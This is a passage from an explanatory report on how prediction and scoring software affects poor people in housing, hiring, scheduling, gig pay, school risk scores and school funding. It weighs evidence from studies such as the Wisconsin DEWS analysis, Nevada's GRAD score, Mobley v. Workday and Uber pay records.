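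Suppose a city has 100 homes for 1,000 homeless people and houses the 60 people in the top group first. That leaves 40 homes for the 400 people in the next group, so each has a 10 percent chance of getting one. If 20 more people enter the top group, that chance falls to 5 percent, although nothing about the 400 has changed. With 200 homes, it would be 30 percent even with the larger top group.

Moon and Guha also show that officials and homeless people can reasonably see the same ranking differently. Using shelter data from a large North American city, they modeled what would happen if the city had homes for 5 percent of its shelter population and housed families before single adults. Refugees, who were more often in families, would have a 5.5 percent chance of getting a home, against 4.4 percent for everyone else. An official would see a gap of about one percentage point, while a single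 man in the shelter would see refugees as 26 percent more likely to be housed. Reserving 70 percent of the homes for families and 30 percent for single adults would halve the relative gap, but some families would wait while single adults moved in.

In their equations, relative gaps between groups can become enormous when homes are very scarce, but only if one group is almost absent from the top of the list. The gap stays modest in the shelter example. They also don't claim that a lottery would be better, since it might pass over someone who is likely to die on the street.

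### Finding people before they lose their homes

Prediction might do more good earlier, when a few months' rent can keep someone housed. *Do Homelessness Prevention Programs Prevent Homelessness?* (Phillips and Sullivan, 2023), a randomised trial in Santa Clara County, California, found that people offered emergency financial help, averaging about $2,000, were 81 percent less likely to become homeless within six months. But only a few percent of those not offered help became homeless in that time, so most of the money went to people who would have kept their homes anyway.

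A good model could direct more homelessness prevention help to families likely to enter a shelter. In *Efficient Targeting of Homelessness Prevention Services for Families*, Shinn, Greer and colleagues (2013) tested this on past records of about 11,000 families who had applied to a prevention programme in New York City. They report that a short statistical model would have picked out 26 percent more of the families who later entered a shelter than the programme's staff had, while serving the same number of families. This shows that the model was better at finding families at risk, but not that those families would have benefited as much from help as the families staff chose.

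Los Angeles County's prediction programme draws on health and social service records and often contacts people before they have asked for help with housing. The county can't judge the programme by how many participants stay housed, because even in a high-risk group many people would have kept their homes without it. The California Policy Lab, the university research group that built the model, has therefore set up a randomised trial.

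## Work: does hiring, scheduling and pay-setting software leave low-wage workers worse off?

For the imaginary mother who packs boxes in a warehouse and delivers takeaways at weekends, software can screen her job applications, set her shifts, price each delivery and shut her out of an app. TechTonic Justice's count of 32.4 million exposed low-wage workers does not measure whether these uses leave them worse off. The answer differs across the four uses, and in each it is hard to separate the software's effects from the employer's choices.

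### Screening applicants for hourly jobs

Suppose she applies to a clothes shop that receives 300 applications for ten jobs. The online form starts with questions that can rule her out at once, such as whether she can work on Sundays. A questionnaire may then ask how much she agrees with statements about her moods or patience, and the software scores her answers against a profile of good employees. A résumé filter compares her past jobs with the advertisement. The manager may interview only the 40 highest-scoring applicants.

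Some filters reject people for reasons that have little to do with the job. Fuller, Raman and colleagues (2021) found in *Hidden Workers* that about half of the companies they surveyed screened out applicants with an employment gap of more than six months. This would exclude a mother who had stopped work for that long to look after a sick child. In *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), Cathy O'Neil describes Kyle Behm, a student with bipolar disorder who applied for a minimum-wage job at a Kroger supermarket and learned from a friend there that a personality test had ruled him out. Other large employers with similar tests also rejected him.

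A hiring test shared by many employers can do more damage than one prejudiced manager. If ten employers independently accept one applicant in five, someone who applies to all ten has an 89 percent chance of at least one acceptance. If all ten use the same score and threshold, that chance is only 20 percent.

However, one of the best studies of hourly hiring found little harm. *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (Autor and Scarborough, 2008) examined a retail chain whose 1,363 stores replaced informal screening with a computer-scored test. Minority applicants scored lower on average, but the stores hired as many of them as before, and new employees stayed at least 10 percent longer. Managers' informal judgements had probably favoured much the same people as the test. The study covers only one employer, so it can't show what happens when many employers rely on one vendor.

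### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California may decide who is responsible when such a tool discriminates. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* that he sued Workday in February 2023. Three more named applicants have since joined the lawsuit.

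One of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a job advertisement with those in a résumé and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. In July 2024 the court ruled that the applicants could sue Workday as an agent of the employers. Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* that the court set a limit. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not responsible, because it takes no part in choosing whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly do take part, by rejecting some candidates and recommending others. CoreLogic won its housing case on a similar distinction, because the landlord had chosen the settings.

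In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claim together, and more than 15,000 have joined. In September 2026 the applicants asked to bring their race, sex, age and disability claims as nationwide class actions. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked the court to stop the older applicants from pursuing the age claim together. The judge will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

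Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the defence of Workday, which calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that employers choose whether to switch on the disputed features and that their recruiters decide whom to reject. It says there is no evidence that the software ever scored most of the 15,000 people. It also says applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not.

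That comparison proves little, because most applications are rejected. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, or one for every 13 applications. Mobley's run of rejections is also weak evidence. An applicant with an average chance of an offer each time would almost never be rejected 100 times in a row, but an applicant with a 2 percent chance each time would be about 13 percent of the time.

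A proper test for age bias would compare the grades the software gave older and younger people who had similar qualifications and applied for the same jobs. The applicants may never get the data for this test. Workday says the data they obtained contains no ages, and the court has refused to make the company hand over its customers' records. The judge also ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's own bias tests, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The court could therefore decide who is liable for hiring software without establishing whether Workday's software is biased.

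Even a victory for Mobley would help poor applicants only indirectly, because American discrimination law does not treat low income as a protected characteristic. If a filter rejected a mother for a gap in her work history, she would have to show that it rejected members of a protected group, such as women, at a higher rate.

### How a sales forecast becomes a cancelled shift

If the shop hires her, software may also build her schedule. It uses past sales, the weather and planned promotions to predict how many customers will come in each hour, then calculates how many staff the shop needs. Suppose a shop wants one assistant for every 20 customers an hour and expects 120 on Saturday evening, so it schedules six assistants. On Friday the weather forecast changes to rain, and the software lowers its prediction to 80 customers an hour and recommends four assistants. The manager cancels two five-hour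 shifts, which saves $150 at $15 an hour. The two assistants each lose $75 and may still have to pay a babysitter.

The shop could use the forecast and still fix its schedule two weeks ahead, if it accepted two idle assistants on a wet Saturday. Managers cancel shifts because their bosses judge them on labour costs, and the software shows them where to cut.

The Shift Project surveys hourly workers at large American shops and restaurants. Schneider and Harknett, who run it, report in *It's About Time* (2019) that about two-thirds of these workers got less than two weeks' notice of their schedules, and that about one in seven had a shift cancelled in the previous month. For *Hard Times* (2021), they analysed answers from 37,263 workers and found that those with short notice, on-call shifts or last-minute changes were more likely to go hungry, fall behind on utility bills or put off medical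 care. The link also appeared when they followed the same workers over time.

Unstable schedules often come with other bad working conditions, so these surveys can't fully isolate their effect. Better evidence comes from a 2017 Seattle law that required large employers to give workers more notice of their schedules. *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty* (Harknett, Schneider and Irwin, 2021) compared workers in Seattle with those in other cities. After the law took effect, schedules in Seattle became more predictable, and workers slept better and had fewer money problems.

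### The trial at Gap

*Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes a randomised trial at the clothing chain Gap, which suggests that unstable schedules lose employers money. The trial ran for 35 weeks in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago; 19 stores changed their scheduling and nine served as a comparison. Gap had already ended on-call shifts and introduced two weeks' notice of schedules throughout the company, so the trial tested further changes. The 19 stores aimed for consistent start and finish times, gave some staff a soft guarantee of 20 hours a week, added workers at selected busy times, and let staff swap shifts through an app.

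Sales rose by 7 percent and sales per hour of labour by 5 percent relative to the comparison stores. The researchers also found that customers caused less of the instability than managers assumed. Much of it came from head office, which changed promotions at short notice and gave stores inaccurate information about deliveries.

The trial covered a small number of stores at one company, and the changes were introduced together, so it is unclear which of them raised sales. But it shows that a shop can use scheduling software and still give workers steadier hours. Shops may be slow to follow Gap's example because cancelling a shift reduces that week's wage bill, while sales lost because staff are tired or inexperienced don't appear in any report.

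### How an app prices a delivery

At weekends, the mother can choose when to log in, but the app determines which deliveries she is offered and what each one pays. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) examined seven American platforms and found that six set pay with formulas they don't fully disclose. In 2022 Uber began replacing fixed rates per mile and minute with "Upfront Fares", which take account of the expected length of a trip, the distance to the pickup and demand at the destination. DoorDash bases its offers on time, distance and "desirability", but would not explain how it measures desirability. Amazon Flex, the exception, pays flat rates of $18 to $25 an hour.

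Most platforms also rank workers to decide who gets the best jobs. Shipt, a grocery service, averages a shopper's last 50 customer ratings and offers the best-paying orders to those with the highest scores. A shopper in Houston received one star because the store had run out of several items, and the shopper needed two weeks to recover.

Bonuses can lead people to accept work at a loss. DoorDash offered Mae D., a new driver in Oregon, $600 if she completed 250 deliveries in two months. To reach that number, she accepted a 60-mile round trip for $10. At the IRS mileage rate of 56 cents, the trip cost her $33.60. Her average pay after vehicle costs was $14.04 an hour with the bonus and $8.50 without it.

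### What an hour of gig work pays

Suppose the mother is logged in for ten hours over a weekend and spends six of them on deliveries. She drives 120 miles and receives $150, including tips. Her car costs $75 at 62.5 cents a mile, the tax authority's rate for late 2022, which allows for fuel, repairs, insurance and the car's loss of value.

| | Per hour on deliveries | Per hour logged in |
|---|---:|---:|
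| Before vehicle costs | $25.00 | $15.00 |
| After vehicle costs | $12.50 | $7.50 |

A platform could advertise $25 an hour and a campaigner could report $7.50 for the same driver's weekend of deliveries. The lower figure is closer to what she gains, but it may be too low, because if she would own the car anyway, she would have to pay for insurance whether or not she made deliveries. If the work adds only 35 cents a mile to her costs, she earns $10.80 an hour. People can also disagree about how much waiting time to count as work. A driver parked outside a restaurant is plainly working, but one who leaves the app open while she cooks dinner at home can use some of that time for herself.

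These choices explain much of the disagreement over gig pay. BRG (2025), an analysis of Californian earnings published by an industry coalition, counts only the time between accepting a job and finishing it. Jacobs, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Gig Passenger and Delivery Driver Pay in Five Metro Areas*, account for waiting time and vehicle costs. They analysed 52,370 trips by 1,088 drivers who used an earnings-tracking app in January 2022.

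| Median hourly pay after vehicle costs | Without tips | With tips |
|---|---:|---:|
| Passenger drivers, California | $7.12 | $9.09 |
| Passenger drivers, Boston, Chicago and Seattle | $10.64 | $12.94 |
| Delivery drivers, California | $5.93 | $13.62 |
| Delivery drivers, Boston, Chicago and Seattle | $0.48 | $9.87 |

Outside California, the typical delivery driver earned almost nothing until customers tipped.

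Human Rights Watch surveyed a non-representative sample of 127 platform workers in Texas. They received $16.90 an hour including waiting time, or $7.53 after vehicle costs. Human Rights Watch then subtracted $2.41 for benefits to reach its headline figure of $5.12, well below the federal minimum wage of $7.25. That deduction is too large because it is based on what the average private employer spends on benefits, including health insurance and pensions that many minimum-wage jobs don't provide. Subtracting only the employer's share of Social Security and Medicare taxes would leave about $7, still slightly below the minimum.

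### Does the pricing software lower pay?

Workers may be poorly paid for reasons other than the algorithm that sets their pay. The best evidence on the algorithm's effect comes from a British study of 1.5 million Uber trips, *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025). The Oxford-led team worked with 258 drivers who had obtained their records under data protection law. In early 2023 Uber began replacing a fixed commission with "dynamic pricing", under which the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary separately.

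| Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Most of the fall therefore came from longer waits. The two rows imply that drivers spent about 60 percent of their logged-in time on trips or driving to pickups before the change, and 53 percent after. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards.

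Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25 percent, as the company maintains, but its median share rose to 29 percent. Uber took more than half of some fares and lost money on others. Its share tended to be highest on expensive trips, so it kept more money per hour of driving despite the unchanged average.

Binns and colleagues do not claim that dynamic pricing caused the fall in hourly pay. More drivers may have joined, or demand may have changed. The volunteers may also have had more complaints about Uber than most drivers. In the United States, *FairFare* (2025) found that Uber's fees averaged 30 percent of the fare across 76,625 rides by 45 drivers, but its sample is too small to settle the question.

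In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), law professor Veena Dubal argues that platforms use data about each worker to pay people different amounts for similar work, under formulas that keep changing and that workers cannot see. Two drivers with the same skills and hours can then earn different wages, and neither can predict next week's income. She compares this uncertainty to gambling. Uber's chief executive has described the company's aim as "offering the right trip, at the right price to the right driver", and the company states in its privacy notice that it considers how likely a driver is to accept a trip.

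That is consistent with Dubal's theory but doesn't prove it, because a platform could also use such data to send short trips to drivers who prefer them. The British records fit one part of her argument. Drivers who had similar pay before dynamic pricing had more unequal pay after it, and differences in hours or experience did not explain why. But those whose pay held up tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered. If Uber simply paid each driver the least she would take, the drivers most willing to accept trips should have done worst. A direct test would offer the same trip to pairs of drivers at the same moment and compare the pay offered.

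### Losing an account

A platform can dismiss a worker by closing her account, which it calls deactivation. The grounds include violence and theft, but also late deliveries, low ratings and too many cancelled jobs. Some apps lock workers out when face-recognition software fails to match a selfie to the photo on file.

In November 2020 Shipt told Sandra C., a shopper in Texas, that more than 10 percent of her deliveries were late. Screenshots showed one late delivery out of more than 60. She took the required online course because that seemed easier than appealing, but Shipt closed her account, claiming she had not completed the course. She had to take it twice more and lost hundreds of dollars in earnings.

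In the Texas survey, 40 of the 127 workers had lost an account at least once, and nearly half of those 40 said the platform eventually cleared them. That share is a rough guide at best, since it rests on what about 19 people reported. The success rate of appeals may be higher, because more than a third of the deactivated workers could not work out how to appeal. American platforms have the records needed to calculate that rate but generally don't have to publish them.

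Platforms have good reason to act quickly when a passenger reports an assault, but when the complaint is about late groceries, they could investigate before cutting off someone's income. Amazon says a person is always involved when it ends a Flex driver's work. An EU directive and several US bills would restrict fully automated dismissals.

### Flexibility, access and contractor status

The platforms' best argument is that they offer work that other employers don't. Someone with a gap in her work history can start without passing a résumé filter, and can stop without asking a manager when her child falls ill. In a 2021 Pew survey that Human Rights Watch cites, 49 percent of platform workers gave control over their schedule as a major reason for taking the work. *The Value of Flexible Work* (Chen, Chevalier and colleagues, 2019) estimated that drivers gained more than twice as much from Uber's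 flexible arrangement as they would from less flexible work. One of the researchers worked for Uber, and the data predate the company's current pricing, but the finding fits what many drivers say.

The software can reduce that freedom. In a DoorDash pilot, workers got priority for the best orders only if they accepted at least 70 percent of offers and completed at least 100 deliveries in 30 days. A mother who works only at weekends would struggle to qualify.

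Many of the other losses arise because American platforms generally treat their workers as independent contractors, so they don't have to pay the minimum wage, overtime or vehicle costs. Jacobs and colleagues point out that companies have an incentive to sign up more drivers than they need, because drivers cost them nothing while waiting. They also blame the small number of competing platforms and workers' lack of better options. A fixed rate per mile would not solve any of these problems.

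Drivers' legal status mainly affects who bears the costs of the work, while pay-setting software affects how predictable and how equal their pay is. Amazon Flex drivers are contractors, so they pay for their own cars, but they earn a flat hourly rate and know what a shift will earn. British Uber drivers have had the legal status of "workers", with a right to the minimum wage, since a Supreme Court ruling in 2021. However, Uber pays them only from the moment they accept a trip, and their pay became harder to predict when the pricing software changed.

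Making platforms pay for waiting time would remove their reason to keep too many drivers logged in, but it would also give them a reason to limit who can log in and when. Drivers who could still log in would probably earn more per hour, but the mother might open the app on a Saturday and be unable to log in.

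## Learning: do risk scores help the pupils they single out?

Landlords and benefit agencies use risk scores mainly to refuse people or investigate them. Schools use the scores to decide who gets extra help, so a pupil with a bad score ought to gain from it. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) cites a federal survey in which 52 percent of responding schools had an early warning system by 2014–15. These systems identify pupils likely to drop out. Some use a simple rule, such as a warning when a pupil's average grade falls below a set level, and others use machine learning.

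### How Wisconsin scored its pupils

Wisconsin introduced its Dropout Early Warning System, or DEWS, in 2012. To score the eighth-graders of 2020–21, the program used records of pupils who had been in eighth grade between 2011 and 2016, because the state knew which of them had graduated on time. It used more than 40 facts about pupils and their schools, including test scores, attendance, discipline, family income, race and school size. It identified combinations of these facts that had tended to precede a failure to graduate, then gave each current pupil a score from 0 to 100 for the chance of finishing high school in four years.

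The state set a threshold of 78.5 and allowed about three points either way for error. A pupil who scored below roughly 75.5 was "high risk", one above 81.5 was "low risk", and those in between were "moderate". About 11 percent of pupils got the high-risk label each year.

School counsellors mostly used the labels to sort new ninth-graders. The state advised them to look at high-risk pupils first, and a label could lead to tutoring or counselling. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state gave schools no set instructions for acting on a score and did not systematically record what help pupils received. A boy who missed school to look after his brother could have the same score as a classmate who struggled to read, so the counsellor had to work out what each of them needed.

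### False alarms and race

*False Alarm* (Feathers, 2023), an investigation by the news site The Markup, reported that the system was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a pupil would not graduate on time. Perdomo and colleagues similarly found that just under 70 percent of high-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 97 percent of low-risk pupils. High-risk pupils were therefore about ten times as likely not to graduate on time. Some of them may have graduated on time because someone stepped in, in which case the prediction would count as a false alarm even though the help worked.

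The Markup also obtained the state's own analysis, which put the false-alarm rate 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils than for white ones. Perdomo and colleagues found that the scores exaggerated the risk more for white pupils, which sounds like the opposite. Both findings can be true, as two imaginary groups of 1,000 pupils show.

| | White pupils | Black pupils |
|---|---:|---:|
| Labelled high risk | 50 | 400 |
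| Labelled high risk but graduated on time | 40 | 260 |
| All who graduated on time | 940 | 750 |
| Share of high-risk labels that were wrong | 80% | 65% |
| Share of graduates who had been labelled high risk | 4% | 35% |

Here the label is more often correct for Black pupils, but a Black pupil who graduates is eight times as likely to have been labelled. The 42-point gap is probably also a difference in how often pupils who graduated had been labelled.

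Which figure matters more depends on what a school does with the label. If the label mostly lowers teachers' expectations, Black pupils suffer because more of them get it. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) reports that pupils found the labels stigmatising and discouraging, and that educators said they had received little training in how the predictions worked. If the label brings real help, the problem is that the scores understate white pupils' chances of graduating more than other pupils'. Among pupils with an actual 80 percent chance of graduating, white pupils scored about 35 and others about 60, so a school that helped the lowest scorers first would reach the white pupils first.

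### Did the high-risk label change anything?

Perdomo and colleagues tested this by comparing pupils just above and just below the threshold. A pupil who scored 75.4 was labeled high risk and one who scored 75.6 was labeled moderate risk, though the two were otherwise nearly identical. If the high-risk label brought useful help, pupils just below the threshold should graduate at a higher rate than those just above it.

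Among 1,888 pupils close to the threshold, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (margin of error −2 to 11.6). The moderate label, compared with the low-risk one, was linked to a 2.2-point rise (−2.7 to 7.1). The Markup, which saw the work before publication, reported that the system had "no effect". The September 2023 version of the study is more cautious, since its estimates are compatible with both no effect and quite a large one. The estimates also apply only to pupils near the threshold, and a pupil with a score of 30 might have gained more from attention or needed far more than a counsellor could give.

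An accurate risk score could still make no difference to pupils. The counsellor may already know which pupils are in trouble. She may have 80 names and time for only 20, and a better ranking doesn't add counsellors, just as a better ranking of homeless people doesn't add homes. Much of the score may also reflect things she can't change, such as a family's income. The pupils most likely to drop out may not be the ones an hour of tutoring a week would keep in school.

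### Could the school's name do the same job?

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data the state held on each pupil, and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores and local incomes. They tested both on about 40,000 pupils whose records had not been used to train either model.

Of the 11 percent of pupils whom the full model ranked lowest, 61 percent graduated on time, compared with 68 percent for the model that used only schools and districts. The full model was better at finding future dropouts, but both groups were far below the state's average of about 90 percent. If a tutoring scheme raised each pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points, tutoring the roughly 4,400 pupils on either list would produce about 220 extra graduates.

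That argument depends on tutoring working equally well for both groups. It might work better for the second group, whose attendance and test scores were higher, or those pupils might need it less. The simpler model also has a drawback for poor families, because it gives everyone in a district the same score and so misses a struggling child in a prosperous suburb. One pupil in ten in the test had less than a 90 percent predicted chance of graduating but would not have been on the school-based list.

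Five schools out of more than 500 accounted for a tenth of Wisconsin's dropouts, and more than 90 percent of their pupils qualified for free or reduced-price lunch. Finding those schools doesn't require 40 facts about each child. Money sent to a whole school can also pay for smaller classes, which a counsellor can't arrange for a single pupil. The researchers warn against applying the result to places with a different geography, such as New York City, because it depends on how sharply Wisconsin's districts separate rich from poor.

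The state withdrew the scores on October 12, 2023. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* tells districts to use their own data instead. On-time graduation reached a record 92 percent in 2024–25, but this is little evidence of the withdrawal's effect, because the state had already scored most of the pupils in that class in middle school.

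### Warnings that came with help

A few randomised trials have tested warnings together with a plan for acting on them. *Getting Students on Track for Graduation* (Faria, Sorensen and colleagues, 2017) assigned about half of 73 Midwestern high schools to adopt an early warning system, with teams of staff to review the data and choose a response. After a year, 10 percent of pupils in those schools were chronically absent, compared with 14 percent in the other schools. The share who had failed a course was 21 percent, compared with 26 percent. Suspensions and low grade averages did not change. The trial was too short to measure graduation, and many schools struggled to put the system into practice.

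Mentoring has a mixed record. In Check & Connect, a mentor watches a pupil's attendance and grades for signs of trouble and meets the pupil and family regularly. *The Effect of Mentoring on School Attendance and Academic Outcomes* (Guryan, Christenson and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of the programme in Chicago. Children who started in grades 5 to 7 missed about four fewer days a year, a fall of 23 percent. Younger children did not benefit, and neither group's test scores clearly improved.

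Intensive tutoring has done more for learning. *Not Too Late* (Guryan, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) reports two trials in Chicago high schools in which a tutor taught maths to two pupils at a time, every school day. Maths scores rose by 0.18 to 0.40 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to between the 57th and 66th. The trials did not test risk scores, and a school could use last year's maths grades to choose pupils for tutoring.

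### How a score came to decide Nevada's school funding

Nevada pays schools extra for each "at-risk" pupil. Until 2023, that meant any pupil eligible for free or reduced-price meals. It now means a pupil with a low GRAD score, a prediction of on-time graduation that the software company Infinite Campus calculates from about 75 factors. These include test scores, household size and how often parents log in to the school's website, according to *A State Uses AI to Determine School Funding* (Lieberman, 2024). The score runs from 50 to 150, and the cut-off in the first year was 72.

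Figures from the Nevada Department of Education show what the change did.

| | 2022–23, by meal eligibility | 2023–24, by GRAD score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pupils who brought extra money | 271,618 | 63,049 |
| Total extra money | $66.9 million | $197.8 million |
| Extra money per pupil | $246 | $3,138 |
| Clark County, which includes Las Vegas | $51.8 million | $165.3 million |
| Churchill County | $637,000 | $555,000 |
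| Mater Academy of Nevada, a charter school group | $470,000 | $141,000 |

More than three-quarters of the pupils were no longer counted, but total funding nearly tripled. The largest districts gained a lot, while some schools with many poor children lost money. Mater's count fell from 1,951 pupils to 45, and its head told Lieberman she was considering cuts to after-school tutoring.

Educate Nevada Now (2024), a group that campaigns for school funding, described what appears to be the same school and said it had to cut its budget by several million dollars. Mater's at-risk money fell by only about $330,000, so most of the shortfall must have been money the school had expected but did not receive. About 1,300 of its pupils were verifiably poor, and at the new rate they would have brought in about $4 million.

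The state had sensible reasons to abandon the old measure. Under a federal rule, a school with enough poor pupils can offer free meals to all its pupils, so eligibility no longer separated poor children from others. Officials expected the old measure to cover 380,000 pupils, or 78 percent of the total. Megan Peterson, a deputy superintendent, told Lieberman that $200 a pupil buys no useful service. The new count was also close to the share of pupils who fail to graduate on time, about 19 percent.

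However, the count was bound to be near that figure, because state law defines at-risk pupils as the fifth who most need help to graduate, according to the Nevada Department of Education's *The Use of GRAD Score to Identify At-Risk Weighted Funding*. The share would still be a fifth if every pupil in Nevada improved or if a recession doubled the number in trouble. Some flagged pupils bring no at-risk money because the state already pays a different supplement for their disability or for learning English.

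Infinite Campus says its predictions are about 95 percent accurate, but a program that predicted graduation for everyone would be right about 81 percent of the time. The company also admits that the score is less reliable for third-graders than for ninth-graders, because third-graders have shorter records. It keeps the formula secret, so a head teacher can't check why a homeless pupil scores above the cutoff.

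### Who gains and loses from Nevada's score

Tanner, Krausen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator*, evaluated the score for the state. Most of the pupils flagged are poor, and 74 percent come from families the state has already matched to an aid programme such as SNAP. But the Commission on School Funding (2025), which advises the state, noted that only 36 percent of the children in such families are flagged. The model rates the other 64 percent as likely to graduate, so their schools receive no extra at-risk funding for them.

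A school that gets poor children to attend and pass therefore looks less needy than one that doesn't. The money is also unstable. Of the 63,047 pupils who brought at-risk money in the first year, 47 percent no longer did so in the second, including 27 percent whose scores had improved. Most of the rest had left the state's public schools. If Nevada had instead counted children matched to aid programmes, 28 percent would have dropped out of the count. Suppose a school gets $314,000 for 100 flagged pupils and hires four tutors. If the tutoring lifts 27 of the pupils above the cutoff, the school loses about $85,000, roughly the cost of one tutor, unless other pupils fall below it.

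Statewide, nearly as many pupils entered the at-risk group as left it, but the change varied by district. Clark County's count barely moved, while Washoe County, which includes Reno, lost more than a third of its at-risk pupils in a year and about $5 million. Educate Nevada Now's *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage* reports that Clark County then lost $36 million in the school year that ended in 2026. Educate Nevada Now wants the state to fund every child matched to an aid programme. That would be steadier and easier to explain, but funding per child would fall by more than half unless legislators added money.

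Nobody has yet shown whether the at-risk money helps the flagged pupils. In April 2026 the commission's working group was still waiting for data on the money's effects. Tanner and colleagues did find that extra support for the state's lowest-rated schools had generally improved maths and English results, especially in Clark County, though flagged pupils gained somewhat less than their classmates. Those schools teach 23 percent of Nevada's pupils and 39 percent of the flagged ones. Lieberman reports that Jason Goudie, Clark County's finance chief, told a commission meeting that nobody would be arguing about the formula if the state paid $20,000 for every pupil. The commission voted in 2024 to remove the one-fifth limit from the law, and the Commission on School Funding's *Bill Draft Request* (2026) lists the change as a possible bill.

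### When a school's past limits its pupils

A school's past results can be a reasonable guide to where to send tutors but a bad way to judge an individual pupil. This happened in England in 2020, when A-levels, the exams that decide university places, were cancelled because of the pandemic. Teachers submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exam regulator, then set grades with an algorithm that relied mainly on the ranking and the school's grades from the previous three years, adjusted if the 2020 pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors.

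In a class of 20 maths pupils at a school where nobody had recently done better than a B, the algorithm would probably have given the best pupil a B, even if her teachers were sure she would have earned an A*. For classes of five or fewer, where past results meant little, it used the teachers' grades, which were usually higher. Private schools have more small classes, and their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points from the year before, compared with 2 points at comprehensive schools.

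Ofqual's interim report (2020) shows that the algorithm lowered 39 percent of teachers' grades. Compared with what teachers had proposed, it cut the share of pupils with a C or better by 10.4 percentage points among the poorest and 8.3 points among the richest. After four days of protest, the government let pupils keep their teachers' grades if these were higher. As a result, 38 percent of grades were A or A*, up from 25 percent in 2019. The algorithm had prevented such inflation nationally, as Ofqual intended, but it could not identify which pupils would have done better than their school's past results.

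### Police and school laptops

Data that a school collects to help a child can also end up with the police. In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office combined the school district's early warning data with child-welfare and police records to list pupils who might "fall into a life of crime". Bedi and McGrory (2020) reported in the Tampa Bay Times that 420 children were on the list. A child could be listed for getting a D, missing school or being a victim of abuse, and neither the children nor their parents were told. The sheriff's office said it used the list only to offer mentoring and support. In 2021, the district restricted the office's access to school data.

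A false positive is much more harmful to a child here than in Wisconsin, because the person who acts on it is armed and can make arrests. The same office ran a related programme in which deputies repeatedly visited the homes of people it expected to offend, some of them teenagers. In 2024 it settled a lawsuit over those visits and admitted that it had violated the residents' constitutional rights.

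Many schools also use software that scans what pupils type and search for, looking for signs of suicide, violence or bullying. It usually monitors school laptops and accounts, so pupils who can't afford their own computer are watched more closely, according to *Online and Observed* (2021) by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group. A richer classmate can write a diary or look up a health problem on a private laptop. *Hidden Harms* (2022), from the same group, reports that 44 percent of teachers at schools with such software knew of a pupil whom the police had contacted because of it.

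Lurye (2025) of the Associated Press obtained ten months of records from Lawrence, Kansas, where the software had flagged about 1,200 incidents. School staff judged almost two-thirds of them to be of no concern, and more than 200 came from homework. That rate of false alarms might be tolerable if a counsellor speaks privately to each pupil and some of the other alerts prevent a suicide. In *Artificial Intelligence–Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2023), Ayer and colleagues interviewed school staff who described alerts about children nobody had known were in danger. The researchers found almost no data on how often this happens or whether pupils at monitored schools are safer.

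## Are people better judges, and does human review catch mistakes?

Critics of automated decisions usually compare them with the correct decisions, while defenders compare them with those an overworked official would make. Dalton, an official quoted by StateScoop, concedes that child-welfare data are biased but says risk scores still help workers make less biased decisions than "gut alone". Both comparisons matter, because a system that wrongly accuses thousands of people needs fixing even if caseworkers would have wrongly accused more, but an agency that switches it off should know how well its replacement works.

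### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose 1,000 people apply for benefits and 100 of the applications contain a serious mistake. Caseworkers and a computer program each review all 1,000 and flag some to investigate.

| | Caseworkers | Program |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rightly flagged | 35 | 60 |
| Wrongly flagged | 35 | 90 |
| Mistakes missed | 65 | 40 |

The caseworkers open fewer needless investigations, but the program misses fewer mistakes. Which is better depends on how much an investigation hurts an honest applicant and how much a missed mistake costs, including what it costs a family that later has to repay the money.

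The program and the caseworkers must also judge the same applications. If the program handles the simple ones and passes the rest to caseworkers, the caseworkers may make more errors even if they are better judges. Someone must also establish the right answers independently, even for applications that nobody flagged, because a test that treats caseworkers' past decisions as correct gives the caseworkers a perfect score by definition.

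### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam wanted software called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications its staff should investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more mistakes among them and treat groups more equally than its caseworkers did. An investigation can distress even applicants who have done nothing wrong, since officials may ask for bank statements, summon them to meetings or visit their homes.

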